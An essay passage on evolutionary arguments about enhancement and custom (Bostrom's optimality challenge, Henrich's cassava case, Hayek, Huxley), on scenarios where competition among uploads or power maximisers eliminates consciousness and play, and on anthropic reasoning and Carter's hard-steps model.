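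The challenge is harder to answer for stimulants such as caffeine and modafinil, which let people sleep less. If sleep only saved energy, plentiful food would again be a sufficient answer. But sleep has other, poorly understood functions, some of which may matter as much today as they ever did. Bostrom and colleagues do not rule out stimulants, because they accept that long experience with a treatment, or good results in animals, can reassure us even when we have no answer to the challenge. Coffee has a much longer record of use than modafinil.

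Sickle-cell anaemia illustrates evolutionary incapacity. In a region with malaria, people with one copy of the sickle-cell variant do better than people with none, who catch malaria more easily, and better than people with two, who get the anaemia. Suppose that their fitnesses are 1, 0.9 and 0.2 respectively. The variant then settles at a frequency of

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8) = 1/9,

at which about 20 per cent of babies have one copy, 79 per cent have none and 1.2 per cent have two. Average fitness is about 0.91. It would be 1 if everyone had exactly one copy, but natural selection cannot hold a population there, because two parents with one copy each will pass two copies to a quarter of their children and none to another quarter. Prenatal genetic screening could let parents avoid both outcomes. Nobody has to be cleverer than evolution to see this, since the obstacle is the way that parents' genes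 combine.

Bostrom and colleagues illustrate value discordance with a hypothetical drug that makes people more compassionate. The body could probably have evolved to make a similar substance, so greater compassion presumably did not increase fitness. They suggest this is because a very compassionate person makes less frightening threats, spares enemies who may return, and helps people who will never reciprocate. Those effects reduced the person's fitness but may be good for others, so the drug passes the test if the aim is to benefit society. It is less clear whether the drug would benefit the person taking it, because other people could still take advantage of someone who never retaliates.

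Evolutionary explanations may be too easy to invent, since an enthusiast and an opponent can nearly always think of different reasons why an enhancement did not evolve. Bostrom and colleagues recommend working out what each one implies and treating disagreement among the explanations as ordinary scientific uncertainty. They also require the enthusiast to say how the enhancement would have reduced fitness and to accept that drawback. This is the most useful part of the method, because researchers can look for a drawback once somebody has named it. If nobody can think of one for better memory, for example, the hidden drawback might be something like the mice's pain.

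### Customs that nobody designed

The Austrian-born economist Friedrich Hayek made a similar argument about social institutions. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among millions of people and no planner could collect it all. If a source of tin fails, the price of tin rises, and people all over the world use less of it without knowing why the price rose. Hayek stressed that nobody had designed the price system, and that people had stumbled on it and learned to use it before they understood it.

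In later work, especially *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1973–79), Hayek extended the argument to rules of conduct such as respecting property and keeping promises. Groups that happened to follow these rules prospered, grew and attracted imitators, although their members could not have explained why the rules worked. A legislator who replaces such a rule with one that looks more rational may discard information that nobody wrote down. Hayek still thought people could criticise and revise any particular rule, provided they judged it against their other rules, which they had to take for granted in the meantime. He also admitted in *The Fatal Conceit* (1988) that a tradition's survival does not make it good.

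Hayek's argument is stronger for prices than for customs. A merchant who pays too much for tin loses money within weeks and has a strong reason to stop, but a harmful marriage custom can last for centuries, particularly if the people it harms have no say in whether to keep it. A custom's persistence shows at most that it suited the people who were able to maintain it.

In *The Secret of Our Success*, Joseph Henrich, who studies the evolution of culture, gives the most famous example of a custom that works for reasons its users do not know. The University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* excerpts the book at length. Bitter varieties of cassava, a starchy root crop, contain compounds that release cyanide when eaten. The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the liquid, starch and fibre. They boil the liquid to make a drink, but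 leave the starch and fibre for two more days before baking them. Women spend about a quarter of their day on this work.

According to Henrich, boiling alone removes the bitter taste of bitter cassava and prevents vomiting and diarrhoea, but leaves enough cyanide to cause goitre, nerve damage or paralysis after years of eating it. He imagines a mother who decides that the traditional procedure is meant to remove the bitterness, so she drops the steps that seem unnecessary and has more time for her children. Years later her family falls ill, and nobody can easily trace the illness to her decision. Henrich calls such procedures causally opaque because their users cannot readily work out what each step does. He concludes that people have often done better by copying their elders faithfully than by relying on their own reasoning.

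The chemistry largely supports him. *Evaluation of the health risks related to the presence of cyanogenic glycosides*, a review of cyanide in foods, reports that boiling or frying fresh cassava roots usually leaves at least half of the cyanide. The psychology is more doubtful. Hugo Mercier and Olivier Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, point out that anyone can notice the benefits of the laborious early steps, which make the food less bitter and stop it from causing immediate sickness. The last step takes time but hardly any effort. They asked Darna Dufour, who did much of the research that Henrich relies on, whether this step affected the taste. She replied that the delay gives the bread a more sourdough flavour and a better texture, and that people often commented on how well a woman made her bread.

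Mercier and Morin admit that the Tukanoans may like this bread only because they have always made it that way. They suggest offering both kinds to people from other cultures to see which they prefer. If those people prefer the sourdough, the Tukanoans would not have needed blind faith to keep waiting the two days. The case would then be weaker evidence that cultural selection produces hidden benefits, because the protection from cyanide might be a lucky by-product of a preference for tastier bread. But skipping the wait would still put Henrich's imaginary mother in the same danger, so there would still be a case for caution.

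Taste also helps farmers choose their roots. *Bitter taste in cassava roots correlates with cyanogenic glucoside levels* compared the judgements of 28 farmers with laboratory measurements. Roots from varieties the farmers called "cool" averaged 29 milligrams of cyanide per kilogram, against 153 for those they called "bitter". The ranges overlapped, since some cool roots measured as high as 123 and some bitter ones as low as 22, but the farmers predicted toxicity better after tasting the tip of the root.

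The LessWrong comment *Manioc poisoning in Africa vs. indigenous Amazonian cultures* notes that acute poisoning appears within hours, and argues from this that the procedure for detoxifying cassava came from careful observation and deliberate experiment. That could explain how people learned to avoid acute poisoning, but not how they avoided chronic poisoning. A better criticism in the same discussion is that Henrich picked a problem on which individual reasoning was especially likely to fail, rather than a random one. His example shows that tradition can beat reasoning, but not how often it does.

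Evidence from many customs would be more informative. Henrich cites the biologists Jennifer Billing and Paul Sherman, who collected 4,578 traditional recipes from around the world and found that cooks in hotter climates use more spices, and more of the ones that kill bacteria. This fits the idea that spicing evolved to protect against food poisoning. However, neighbouring cuisines borrow from one another, so the recipes amount to far fewer than 4,578 independent cases. Different spices also grow in hot and cold countries.

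Henrich's own account of imitation also weakens this case. In experiments, children and adults who watch somebody open a box copy even the plainly useless actions. They do so even when alone, and even after the experimenter has told them not to. People who copy like this will preserve useless steps in preparing cassava as faithfully as vital ones. The more blindly people copy, the less reason we have to think a step does anything just because it exists. A burdensome step is more likely to have a function than an easy one, because families that dropped a burdensome but useless step would have benefited.

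Customs can also fail when circumstances change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that someone who copies a technique without understanding it may succeed only while the situation stays the same, since adapting the technique usually requires knowing why it works. An epidemic of paralysis in Mozambique in 1981 is an example. A reader quoted the doctor Hans Rosling's account of it in a comment on Mercier and Morin's article. Everyone knew that cassava needed three days of processing, but because everyone did it, nobody had heard of anyone being poisoned. After a terrible harvest, the government offered very high prices for processed cassava. Farmers sold all they had, came home hungry and ate roots straight from the fields.

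### Is evolution a master engineer?

Powell and Buchanan think much opposition to genetic enhancement rests on a mistaken picture of evolution. *The Promise of CRISPR for Human Germline Editing* summarises the argument they attack, which is that evolution has made humans the dominant species by a process too complicated for them to understand, so interfering with it will probably make things worse. In an interview discussed by *The New Atlantis*, Buchanan says his opponents see a human being as "a delicately balanced, harmonious whole". He and Powell reply with a dozen shortcomings of evolution, including that it has left organisms with many poor design features and favours survival rather than the best possible result.

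*The case for biotechnological exceptionalism* recounts Buchanan's example of vitamin C. Our ancestors could make it themselves, but a random mutation about forty million years ago removed the ability, so people who go without fresh food can get scurvy. The example is good evidence that evolution sometimes makes a change for the worse, but it does not refute Bostrom and Sandberg, whose test would probably allow restoring the ability. The loss did little harm while our ancestors ate plenty of fruit, and the unused gene has since picked up so many other faults that natural selection could hardly restore it one small step at a time, whereas an engineer could insert a working copy.

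Powell and Buchanan's 2011 article, also called *Breaking evolution's chains*, criticises this kind of test for assuming strong adaptationism, the belief that natural selection has brought nearly every trait close to the best possible design. They also argue that knowing why a trait evolved is an indirect and sometimes misleading guide to what will happen if we change it. They would rather judge an intervention by the causal relationships in an organism's development, such as which other parts depend on the gene being changed.

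Bostrom and colleagues answer the first charge by pointing out that their test largely involves looking for ways in which evolution is not optimal. They add that overrating evolution would only make the test too strict. Someone who does so will reject some good enhancements, but if even that person finds an adequate answer to the challenge, the rest of us should be more confident. The first point is right, but the second overlooks that overrating evolution can also make the test too lenient. Suppose a geneticist decides that a gene exists to store fat for famines, concludes that it is now obsolete and disables it. If the gene also guides the growth of the heart in the embryo, the evolutionary explanation could be correct and the intervention still disastrous. A geneticist who expects every gene to have a single purpose is especially likely to make this mistake.

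Powell and Buchanan's second criticism is therefore the more important one. Bostrom and colleagues accept much of it. They offer their test as a supplement to clinical trials and detailed biology, and say it would be unnecessary if we fully understood the mechanisms. Powell and Buchanan, in their book chapter, find a "kernel of truth" in appeals to the wisdom of nature and call for cautionary rules of some kind. The two sides still disagree about how much weight evolutionary history deserves while our knowledge of development is incomplete.

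Cassava shows how the two kinds of evidence can work together. *Targeted mutagenesis of the CYP79D1 gene via CRISPR/Cas9-mediated genome editing* describes cassava that scientists gene-edited to contain less cyanide. Value discordance is an obvious answer to the challenge, because a plant gains nothing by being safe for us to eat. But the test also requires asking what the plant would lose. The same paper notes that the poisonous compounds repel animals that eat the plant and, according to recent research, help move nitrogen from the leaves to the roots.

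Wilson and Dufour (2002), in *Why "Bitter" Cassava?*, note that the Tukanoans mainly grow high-cyanide cassava even though low-cyanide varieties are available. Higher yields may be part of the reason. *Adding Value to Cassava Genetic Resources Conserved at CIAT*, a recent review, reports that the reasons for such preferences are still disputed, and that the usual explanation, resistance to pests and disease, lacks strong evidence. The risk of poisoning is a good reason to try the edited plants, but because the farmers' preference is unexplained, a sensible breeder would grow them alongside the old ones for several seasons, in poor soil and with pests present, before advising anyone to switch.

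### How far the presumption reaches

Evolved arrangements deserve the most trust in conditions like those they evolved in. The human kidney does much the same work as it did 50,000 years ago, so a proposal to improve it should meet a high standard of evidence. The human appetite for sugar evolved when sugar was scarce, so its age is no reason to trust it in a city full of cheap sweets. The same principle applies to customs, and if the economist Robin Hanson is right that selection among cultures has weakened, recent customs deserve less deference than old ones.

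The presumption also applies only to what already exists. A mutation that appears next century, or a business practice that spreads next year, will have no more of a track record than an engineer's proposal. If competition replaced a thousand-year-old custom with a ten-year-old one, Chesterton's reasoning would favour the older custom, even though nobody planned the change. People who defend evolved arrangements on these grounds should be as wary of rapid evolution as of rapid reform.

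Bostrom's respect for evolved bodies is therefore consistent with his rejection of the Panglossian view. The 2021 paper mentions that evolution might one day give people an aversion to contraceptives, or a direct desire to have as many children as possible. Natural selection would favour such people wherever these traits led to larger families, whether or not their lives were better.

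## The case that evolution could continue and eliminate what we value

The biologist Thomas Henry Huxley defended Darwin's theory all his life but came to reject Darwin's optimism about where evolution leads. In *The Struggle for Existence in Human Society* (1888), he called it a mistake to think that evolution means a constant tendency towards perfection. Organisms adapt to their conditions, which determine whether they become more complex or simpler. If the Earth slowly cooled, as physicists of his day believed it would, only organisms as simple as the algae that redden snow would survive. Huxley compared this course to the path of a ball fired from a mortar, and he considered the decline as much a part of evolution as the earlier progress.

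Huxley also denied that evolution has any moral direction. A wolf's body is as well suited to catching deer as a deer's is to escaping, so anyone who calls nature kind for equipping the deer should call it cruel for equipping the wolf. Some evolutionists took comfort in the thought that the perfection of descendants makes up for the suffering of their ancestors. Huxley asked how *Eohippus*, a small early relative of the horse, was compensated when one of its descendants won the Derby millions of years later.

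In his 1893 lecture *Evolution and Ethics*, Huxley argued that the phrase "survival of the fittest" contributes to confusion because people take "fittest" to mean "best". If the Thames valley became hot enough, he pointed out, only the animals of a tropical jungle could live there, and they would be the fittest. In the introduction he added in 1894, he wrote that the survivors of any period are the fittest only in being best adapted to its conditions. Huxley concluded that societies improve morally by combating the struggle for existence, although according to Goslee, in *Evolution, Ethics, and Equivocation*, he had earlier seen evolution and social progress as converging.

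In *Ethics and the Struggle for Existence*, a reply published the same year, Stephen found this prospect gloomy and feared that humans would lose a fight against the rest of nature. Huxley also drew too sharp a contrast when he said that virtue requires conduct opposed in every respect to what brings success in the struggle for existence. Cooperation is often a way to win, as Millidge argues. Huxley accepted in a note that moral restraint is, strictly speaking, part of evolution, much as a steam engine's governor is part of the engine it slows down. His more modest claim that fitness is not the same as goodness is sound.

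### The argument for agnosticism

Bostrom leaves aside sudden catastrophes, such as asteroid strikes and engineered plagues, and also the kind of decline that Huxley described, in which life becomes simpler. He asks whether the things we value could disappear even if evolution went on producing greater complexity. In outline, his argument has five steps:

1. A costly trait stays common under competition only while it helps its bearers to survive and multiply.
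2. Consciousness, play and friendship became common under particular conditions, which included brains that nobody could copy or take apart.
3. Technology may remove those conditions.
4. We have no strong reason to think that these traits will still be worth their cost afterwards, and no strong reason to think that they won't.
5. If they are not worth it, and nobody intervenes, agents without them will gradually take over.

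Bostrom says he is not predicting either of the disasters he describes. To defend agnosticism, he only needs to show that they are credible enough to undermine confidence in a good outcome.

Bostrom's scenarios rely on a familiar mechanism, in which evolution can remove traits that are no longer useful. This makes them more credible than a merely imagined disaster, which one could invent against any forecast. Fish that have lived in dark caves for many generations have often lost their eyes, which use energy and are useless there. Their ancestors lived in sunlit rivers, where an observer would have had no reason to doubt the value of eyesight. It is much less clear whether any future environment would make consciousness or play similarly useless.

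### The mindless outsourcers

The first scenario begins with mind uploading, a hypothetical technology. Technicians would freeze and slice a brain, scan the slices, and use software to map every neuron and connection. A powerful enough computer could then run a working model of the brain. An uploaded person, or upload, could make copies of herself as easily as we copy a file.

In Bostrom's story, researchers then learn to separate an uploaded mind into modules and connect them to modules from other minds. Modules that meet a common standard work together more easily and earn more, so the standard spreads. An upload finds that renting a specialist arithmetic module is cheaper than maintaining her own. Later she rents one for language, and eventually one that examines her goals and makes her decisions. An upload who keeps all her own faculties is like somebody who grows his own vegetables.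 She may enjoy it, but more efficient competitors displace her. The scenario ends with a rich and technologically advanced society in which nobody is conscious.

In this scenario, evolution eliminates a trait we value, the conscious mind of a whole person. Such minds were useful in the past because people had to hold all their mental abilities in their own brains, and someone bad at arithmetic could not plug in another person's talent for it. Cheap copying and fast connections between minds would remove that limit. Keeping a complete mind would then be a disadvantage, because its owner would be maintaining abilities she could rent for less.

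Bostrom admits that complete minds might remain the most efficient arrangement. A mathematics module might work well only with a language module tailored to it. He compares this to a question in the economics of the firm, whether a company should do a job itself or hire a contractor. Suppose an upload needs 10 units of computing a day to do her own arithmetic, but only 6 to rent a module. Renting is worthwhile only if finding the module, checking its work and translating its output take less than 4 units a day. Nobody knows how much computing those tasks would take.

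Bostrom does not mind conscious machines replacing biological humans, because he thinks it makes no fundamental moral difference whether a conscious mind runs on neurons or silicon. A single module in his scenario is like the piece of brain that a surgeon removes to treat epilepsy. Bostrom compares large assemblies of modules to companies and states, which most people value only for what they do for conscious beings. But the modules would exchange information much faster than a company's employees do. Without a good theory of consciousness, we cannot rule out that a closely connected assembly would be conscious.

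The scenario also assumes that whoever does the work ends up with the proceeds. In a 2025 talk on whether goodness can compete, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished labour from the values that direct it. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard's work serves what the parents care about. A conscious upload could likewise own a thousand unconscious modules and spend the income on music and friends. Outsourcing would threaten her only if she lost control of the modules, or if owners who spent nothing on music and friends reinvested more and grew faster.

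### All work and no fun

In the second scenario, the workers remain conscious but do dull, repetitive work without a break, perhaps to improve the eighth decimal place of some economic measure. They no longer like the things that people enjoy for their own sake, which for Bostrom include humour, love, games, art, dancing, food, philosophy and parenting.

He says these tastes were adaptive in our evolutionary past, which fits Millidge's view that play helps animals learn and friendship brings help in trouble. But if an employer could copy a fully trained worker, nobody would need to learn through play. If copies were cheap to replace, they would have less need for friends to nurse them through an illness. Play and friendship would then take time away from work.

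Whether fun would be a disadvantage depends on how much it contributes to work. Suppose that two types of upload are equally skilled, but one spends a tenth of its time on play. That type can match the other's output only if play makes each of its working hours about 11 per cent more productive. This seems quite possible for humans, who make mistakes when tired and have many good ideas when they are not working. It is less likely for uploads, because an employer could save a copy of a worker who had just returned from a holiday and start every shift with that copy. One holiday would then be enough for years of work.

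### Why the last two centuries are a poor guide

In reply to the objection that people in rich countries have more wealth and leisure than their great-grandparents had, Bostrom argues that humans are in an evolutionary disequilibrium, meaning that our dispositions have not adapted to present conditions. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as he could. Few men do, because people evolved to want sex and to care for children, and most have no strong desire for descendants as such. Couples in rich countries also often have far fewer children than they could support.

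Two centuries is only about eight human generations, so natural selection has had little time to change these desires. Culture can produce faster change. Bostrom cites a twin study in which Roman Catholic women had about 20 per cent higher reproductive fitness than women of other religions. If a group with that advantage started as 10 per cent of a population and every child kept the parents' religion, the group would make up half the population after about 12 generations, or 300 years. Many children leave their parents' religion, so the real change would be slower.

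Human biology also limits population growth. A couple can have about one child a year, and the child takes about fifteen years to reach sexual maturity. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly, and every copy would be an adult from the start. Bostrom thinks their numbers could double within days.

This matters because average income rises only when output grows faster than population. If output grows by 3 per cent a year and population by 1 per cent, income per person doubles in about 35 years. If population growth rose to 4 per cent and output growth stayed the same, income per person would halve in about 72 years. An upload who doubled the number of her copies every week would have more than a million after 20 weeks. The copies could work, so output would rise too, but nobody could build computers and power stations fast enough to keep up. Incomes would fall until most uploads could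 barely pay their running costs. Bostrom adds that a welfare system that guaranteed every copy a minimum income would soon go bankrupt.

Huxley made a similar forecast about his own country, and it was wrong. *The Struggle for Existence in Human Society* reported that 36 million people lived in the British Isles and that their number was growing by more than 300,000 a year. Huxley expected the struggle for existence to keep getting worse as long as people multiplied without limit. About twice as many people live there now, and they are much better off. The population did not multiply without limit, because families became smaller while output kept growing. Bostrom gives the same explanation for the apparent refutation of Thomas Malthus, the economist who argued that population growth would keep wages low. The good record of the last two centuries comes from a period when people did not want,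 and could not have, enough children for the population to grow faster than the economy.

It is reasonable to hope that the disequilibrium will last for biological humans over the next century or two. Birth rates have fallen as countries have grown richer, and people who have small families might keep persuading the children of large ones to do the same. There is much less reason for such hope with uploads, because even if most of them had no interest in multiplying, a few enthusiasts would be enough to end the disequilibrium. Bostrom thinks we can safely assume that some people alive today would make many copies of themselves if they could.

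### Art and play as signals

Disequilibrium does not explain why people dance, tell jokes and write poetry, since our Stone Age ancestors did seemingly useless things too. Huxley, in *The Struggle for Existence in Human Society*, thought that evolution produced the delight people take in music and natural beauty, but that this delight played no part in causing evolution. If he was right, competition does not protect music. Bostrom considers a more hopeful explanation, that such activities are costly signals. A peacock's huge tail is a burden that only a healthy bird can carry, so peahens can rely on it as a sign of health.

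A signal of this kind is reliable because faking it reduces the sender's fitness more than sending it honestly does. Suppose that an animal gains 10 points of fitness if others believe it is strong, and that displaying takes 4 points from a strong animal and 12 from a weak one. A strong animal gains 6 points overall by displaying, but a weak one would lose 2 even if the display fooled everybody, so it does not display. If advanced agents also needed to prove their abilities to one another, art and play might survive as ways to do so.

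Bostrom gives three reasons for doubt. First, many displays in nature serve to attract mates, and uploads would reproduce without sex. Second, advanced agents might have less wasteful ways to prove what they are like. Banks already give more weight to a borrower's accounts than to his expensive watch, and an auditor might be able to inspect an upload's mind directly. In the example above, an audit that took 1 point from a strong animal would leave it with a gain of 9 instead of 6, so it would stop displaying. Third, a display that uses a lot of resources need not be worth anything in itself. Among the Kwakiutl of the American Northwest, rival chiefs competed by publicly destroying large amounts of their own wealth.

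The argument about sex is the weakest of the three, because people also show off to allies, rivals and employers, and uploads would still have all of those. The argument about audits is more serious, because a mind that runs on a computer might be much easier to inspect than a human one. Signalling is also unlikely to preserve consciousness, because if an unconscious system could play the violin as well as a conscious one, it would impress the audience just as much.

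### Two ways to be outcompeted

Bostrom calls agents eudaemonic if they remain conscious and keep doing things worth doing for their own sake. He distinguishes two ways fitter rivals could outcompete them. The rivals might take over the eudaemonic agents' resources until those agents died out, as usually happens when one organism outcompetes another. Or the eudaemonic agents might survive indefinitely while their shares of the population and its wealth kept shrinking.

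Suppose that eudaemonic agents begin as 99 per cent of a population and grow by 2 per cent a generation, while their rivals grow by 3 per cent. The two groups are equal in number after

ln 99 / ln(1.03/1.02) ≈ 471 generations.

By then, there are about 11,000 times as many eudaemonic agents as at the start. After another 471 generations, they make up only 1 per cent of the population, but their numbers have never fallen and are about 126 million times what they were at the start.

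Eudaemonic agents can survive with an ever-shrinking share of the population only while there is room for everyone to multiply. Suppose instead that the world can hold just a million agents and that the rivals keep the same relative advantage. The number of eudaemonic agents then falls from 990,000 to 500,000 after 471 generations, to 10,000 after 942, and to one after about 1,900.

Colonising space would only postpone the crowding. Bostrom notes that even expansion in all directions at the speed of light cannot keep up with exponential population growth. A civilisation that had expanded at that speed for 1,000 years would need another 1,000 to enlarge its territory eightfold. A population growing by 2 per cent a year would increase eightfold in about 105 years.

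Bostrom thinks it would be a disaster even if eudaemonic agents grew in number but became a smaller share of the population, because their rivals would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported worthwhile lives. Whether one agrees depends on whether one compares the outcome with the starting point or with what was possible. After 471 generations in an uncrowded world, there would be 11,000 times as many worthwhile lives as at the beginning, but perhaps only half as many as if eudaemonic agents had used all the resources. Bostrom also accepts that a smaller share can be better than a larger one. If unconscious robots made the economy ten times richer and came to own half of it, the eudaemonic agents would have five times as much as before.

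Bostrom also does not think that the less efficient group must die out in a war over resources. Unlike plants and animals, intelligent agents can make treaties, and advanced ones might let their allies scan their minds to prove that they would never break one. Rival coalitions would then have reason to bargain for the support of eudaemonic agents, some of whom might end up on the winning side with a permanent guarantee of safety. Bostrom regards such an alliance as a kind of singleton, which is also his remedy for the whole problem.

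### Races and inherent disadvantages

Carlsmith distinguishes two problems that he thinks Alexander conflated in *Meditations on Moloch*. One is a negative-sum race, in which everybody ends up worse off than they would be under some available alternative. Suppose two hostile states each spend 30 units on weapons, but would be equally safe if each spent 10. Each wastes 20 units because it cannot trust the other to disarm. Neither wants this waste, and both would welcome an agreement they could enforce. The remedy is therefore coordination, though it may be very hard to achieve.

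The harder problem arises when people with good values have an inherent disadvantage. Carlsmith approaches it through the strategy-stealing assumption, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano set out in 2019. The assumption is, roughly, that whatever strategy bad agents use to gain influence, good agents could use an equally effective one. For example, someone who wants to make people happy may be competing with a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips. Both need energy, factories and allies, and they can pursue them in the same way until the time comes to use them. If the good side starts with 99 per cent of the resources and can grow as fast as the other, it should keep about 99 per cent.

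In the example with 2 and 3 per cent growth, the assumption fails because something prevents the eudaemonic agents from growing at 3 per cent. If they grow more slowly only because they spend part of their income on enjoyment, they could match their rivals by postponing it. The same reply applies to the all-work-and-no-fun scenario, where patient agents could work as hard as the drudges and enjoy the results later. But the competition might never end, and agents who had postponed enjoyment for a thousand generations might no longer want it.

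The assumption fails more seriously against agents that value growth for its own sake. Carlsmith first called them locusts, then regretted the word as prejudicial and suggested "power maximisers". If burning a whole galaxy would get a fleet to the next one 1 per cent faster, a power maximiser would burn it and move on. The paper-clip machine would not, because it wants the galaxy's matter for paper clips. Good agents could match the power maximiser's speed only by destroying the galaxies they had come for. They could not negotiate a slower race either, because the power maximiser, unlike the two states, does not regard the burning as waste.

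Good agents could be at a disadvantage in other ways too. They may refuse to lie, steal or cause suffering, even when the most effective strategy requires it. They may have to protect fragile human bodies. They may also spend resources making sure that their successors share their values, while their rivals do not care what their successors want. Carlsmith also questions whether the success of liberal societies should reassure us. A century or so of good results comes from only a small part of the range of possible political systems, and some untried system might be both more competitive and much worse.

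How much power maximisers could take depends partly on the physics of war in space. One reader of the transcript thought it about 80 per cent likely that whoever reached a star system first could defend it with few resources, in which case late arrivals could not take it however ruthless they were. Carlsmith is wary of such confidence. He also admits that his example is slightly unfair, because he can choose the opponent with the greatest advantage over good agents, and real competition might never produce that opponent. But competition would still favour small steps towards a perfect power maximiser if valuing growth a little more for its own sake brought a small advantage.

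### Could competence bring good things with it?

Two quantities that usually rise together can stop doing so when a process optimises only one of them. Students who understand a subject tend to get better marks, so marks are a fair guide to understanding. If a school chose its teaching methods solely to raise marks, it would first adopt methods that improved both. Once it had run out of those, it would drill students in old exam papers, even if this left less time for understanding. Similarly, consciousness and friendship may have accompanied success throughout human history because more successful alternatives without them had not yet appeared.

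But increasing one quantity sometimes necessarily increases another. A square with a larger area, for example, must have longer sides. Similarly, optimising for power would preserve consciousness if a sufficiently capable mind had to be conscious.

Carlsmith treats this as an open question. Consciousness might come with any intelligent agent that can model the world and itself and reflect on its own thoughts. Even power maximisers would need great intelligence to build spaceships, solve new problems and fight one another, so a universe full of them might contain a lot of consciousness. They might also form a changing, varied ecosystem in which no single design took over. If so, the all-work-and-no-fun scenario would be more likely than the mindless one.

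He is less hopeful about the other things we value. Pleasure might be part of what it is for an agent to get what it wants, but he finds that harder to believe. He also doubts that beauty comes from good design, as some people argue from the gazelle, because missiles are well designed and he does not find them especially beautiful. Cooperation would probably remain useful, and it might bring something like friendship among agents that needed one another, though not necessarily kindness towards the weak.

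Consciousness would not by itself make such a future good, because it makes suffering possible as well as joy. Carlsmith compares a world of power maximisers to wild nature, which people already disagree about. The deer and wolves in Huxley's essay are conscious, and Huxley thought their lives gave no support to the belief that nature is benevolent. Carlsmith thinks completely unrestrained competition has a serious enough chance of being very bad that we should not simply let it happen. He is also frightened by how much control might be needed to prevent it.

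## Whether the good record was likely or lucky

Bostrom's scenarios about the future would be worrying even if past progress had been inevitable. His other objection to the Panglossian view is that much of that progress may have been luck, which our own position makes hard to detect. He imagines that on 99.9 per cent of the planets where life began, it died out before any intelligent observers appeared. Any observers would then live on one of the remaining planets, among fossils that, like ours, showed life advancing without a break.

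### What a survivor can infer

On an optimistic hypothesis, each planet where life has begun has a 90 per cent chance of producing observers. On a pessimistic one, the chance is 0.1 per cent. Earth produced observers. If we treat Earth as a planet drawn at random, this result is 0.9/0.001 = 900 times as probable on the optimistic hypothesis, and someone who started with even odds should end up 99.9 per cent sure of that hypothesis.

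But we study Earth because we live here, not because we drew it at random. If life has begun on a million planets, the optimistic hypothesis predicts about 900,000 planets with observers and the pessimistic one about 1,000. Observers exist either way, and all of them find an unbroken record. The record therefore has a probability of 1 on both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay even, as they did after the chicken's early feedings.

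The result depends on how many planets life began on. If it had begun on only ten, the pessimistic hypothesis would give about a 1 per cent chance that any of them produced observers. The existence of any observers would then favour the optimistic hypothesis by about 100 to 1.

The ratio of 1 comes from the self-sampling assumption, under which you reason as if you were a random member of the whole population of observers. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) contrasts it with the self-indication assumption, under which your existence supports hypotheses that make it more likely. If every inhabited planet has about the same number of observers, the optimistic hypothesis gives 900 times as many chances for one of them to be you, so the ratio is again 900 to 1.

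Both rules have consequences that are hard to accept. Bostrom illustrates the problem for the self-indication assumption with his story of the presumptuous philosopher. Physicists are about to run an experiment to decide between two theories, one of which implies vastly more observers. The philosopher tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is almost certainly true. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, add that the rule would support any theory, however bizarre, that posits enough observers, such as one that gives every planet a colossal number of copies on "other planes".

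The self-sampling assumption leads to the doomsday argument. Roughly 100 billion people have been born so far. If there will be 200 billion in all, a random person has a 1 in 200 billion chance of having your place in the order of births. If there will be 200 trillion, the chance is a thousand times smaller. Your place therefore favours the shorter human future by 1,000 to 1, even without any evidence about wars or asteroids.

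The same two rules give different answers to a puzzle called Sleeping Beauty. An experimenter wakes a woman once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory between wakings. *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* (2024) explains that on waking she should give heads a probability of one half under the self-sampling assumption and one third under the self-indication assumption. *Against Self-Location* (2024) argues that no way of assigning such probabilities is rationally compelling, so nobody should rely on them to draw conclusions about physics or what exists. The dispute is unresolved, so the fact that Earth has observers might favour the optimistic hypothesis by 900 to 1 or not at all.

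This selection effect conceals only failures that would have left nobody to notice them. People would have survived economic stagnation and noticed it, as a medieval peasant could after centuries in which living standards had hardly risen, so the growth of the last two hundred years is ordinary evidence. It is still limited, because industrialisation began in Britain and other countries copied it, so we cannot tell how long they would have taken on their own. We know more about how likely farming and writing were, because people invented them independently in several parts of the world.

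### The timing of hard steps

Survivors all have an unbroken record, but they can differ in how long their success took. The physicist Brandon Carter used this in 1983 to get round the selection effect. He noticed that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's expected lifetime of 10 billion years. Evolution and the burning of stars are such different processes that there is no obvious reason for them to take similar lengths of time.

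Carter considered three possibilities for how long evolution usually takes to produce observers. If it usually takes much less time than a star lasts, we would expect to find ourselves on a much younger Earth. If it usually takes about as long as a star lasts, that would be a strange coincidence. If it usually takes far longer, most planets would never have observers, and the few that did would tend to get them late. Carter preferred the last possibility and concluded that our existence depended on one or two hard steps, meaning necessary steps that usually take far longer than the time available. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) lists his candidates as the origin of the genetic code and the final breakthrough in brain development.

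A lottery shows why the exceptions are late. Each contestant has an hour to find two winning tickets, one after the other, by drawing at random from two barrels. Finding the winning ticket takes 100 hours on average in one barrel and 10,000 hours in the other, so only about one contestant in two million succeeds. An hour is so short compared with these averages that a winning ticket is about equally likely to turn up in any minute, and the winners' two successes are spread randomly across the hour. On average, winners find the first ticket after 20 minutes and the second after 40, with 20 minutes left.

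In general, if *n* hard steps all happened within a habitable window of length *T*, the expected time left over is

*T*/(*n* + 1).

Carter's figures, with 5 billion years left out of 10 billion, fit a single hard step. Newer climate models suggest that the brightening Sun will make Earth uninhabitable for complex life in only about a billion years. With a total window of 5.2 billion years, the formula gives about four steps. The estimate is rough because we have only one planet, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite an analysis whose 95 per cent confidence interval included anything up to 12 steps.

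The lottery also shows that a step can be hard even if it was completed quickly. Winners spend about 20 minutes on each barrel, although one is a hundred times as hard as the other. Hanson (1998), in *Must Early Life Be Easy?*, applied this reasoning to the origin of life, which happened early in Earth's history. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) likewise warns against using that early date to judge how readily life begins. It cites David Spiegel and Edwin Turner, who calculated that Earth's example is compatible both with life being almost certain to arise and with it being astronomically unlikely to.

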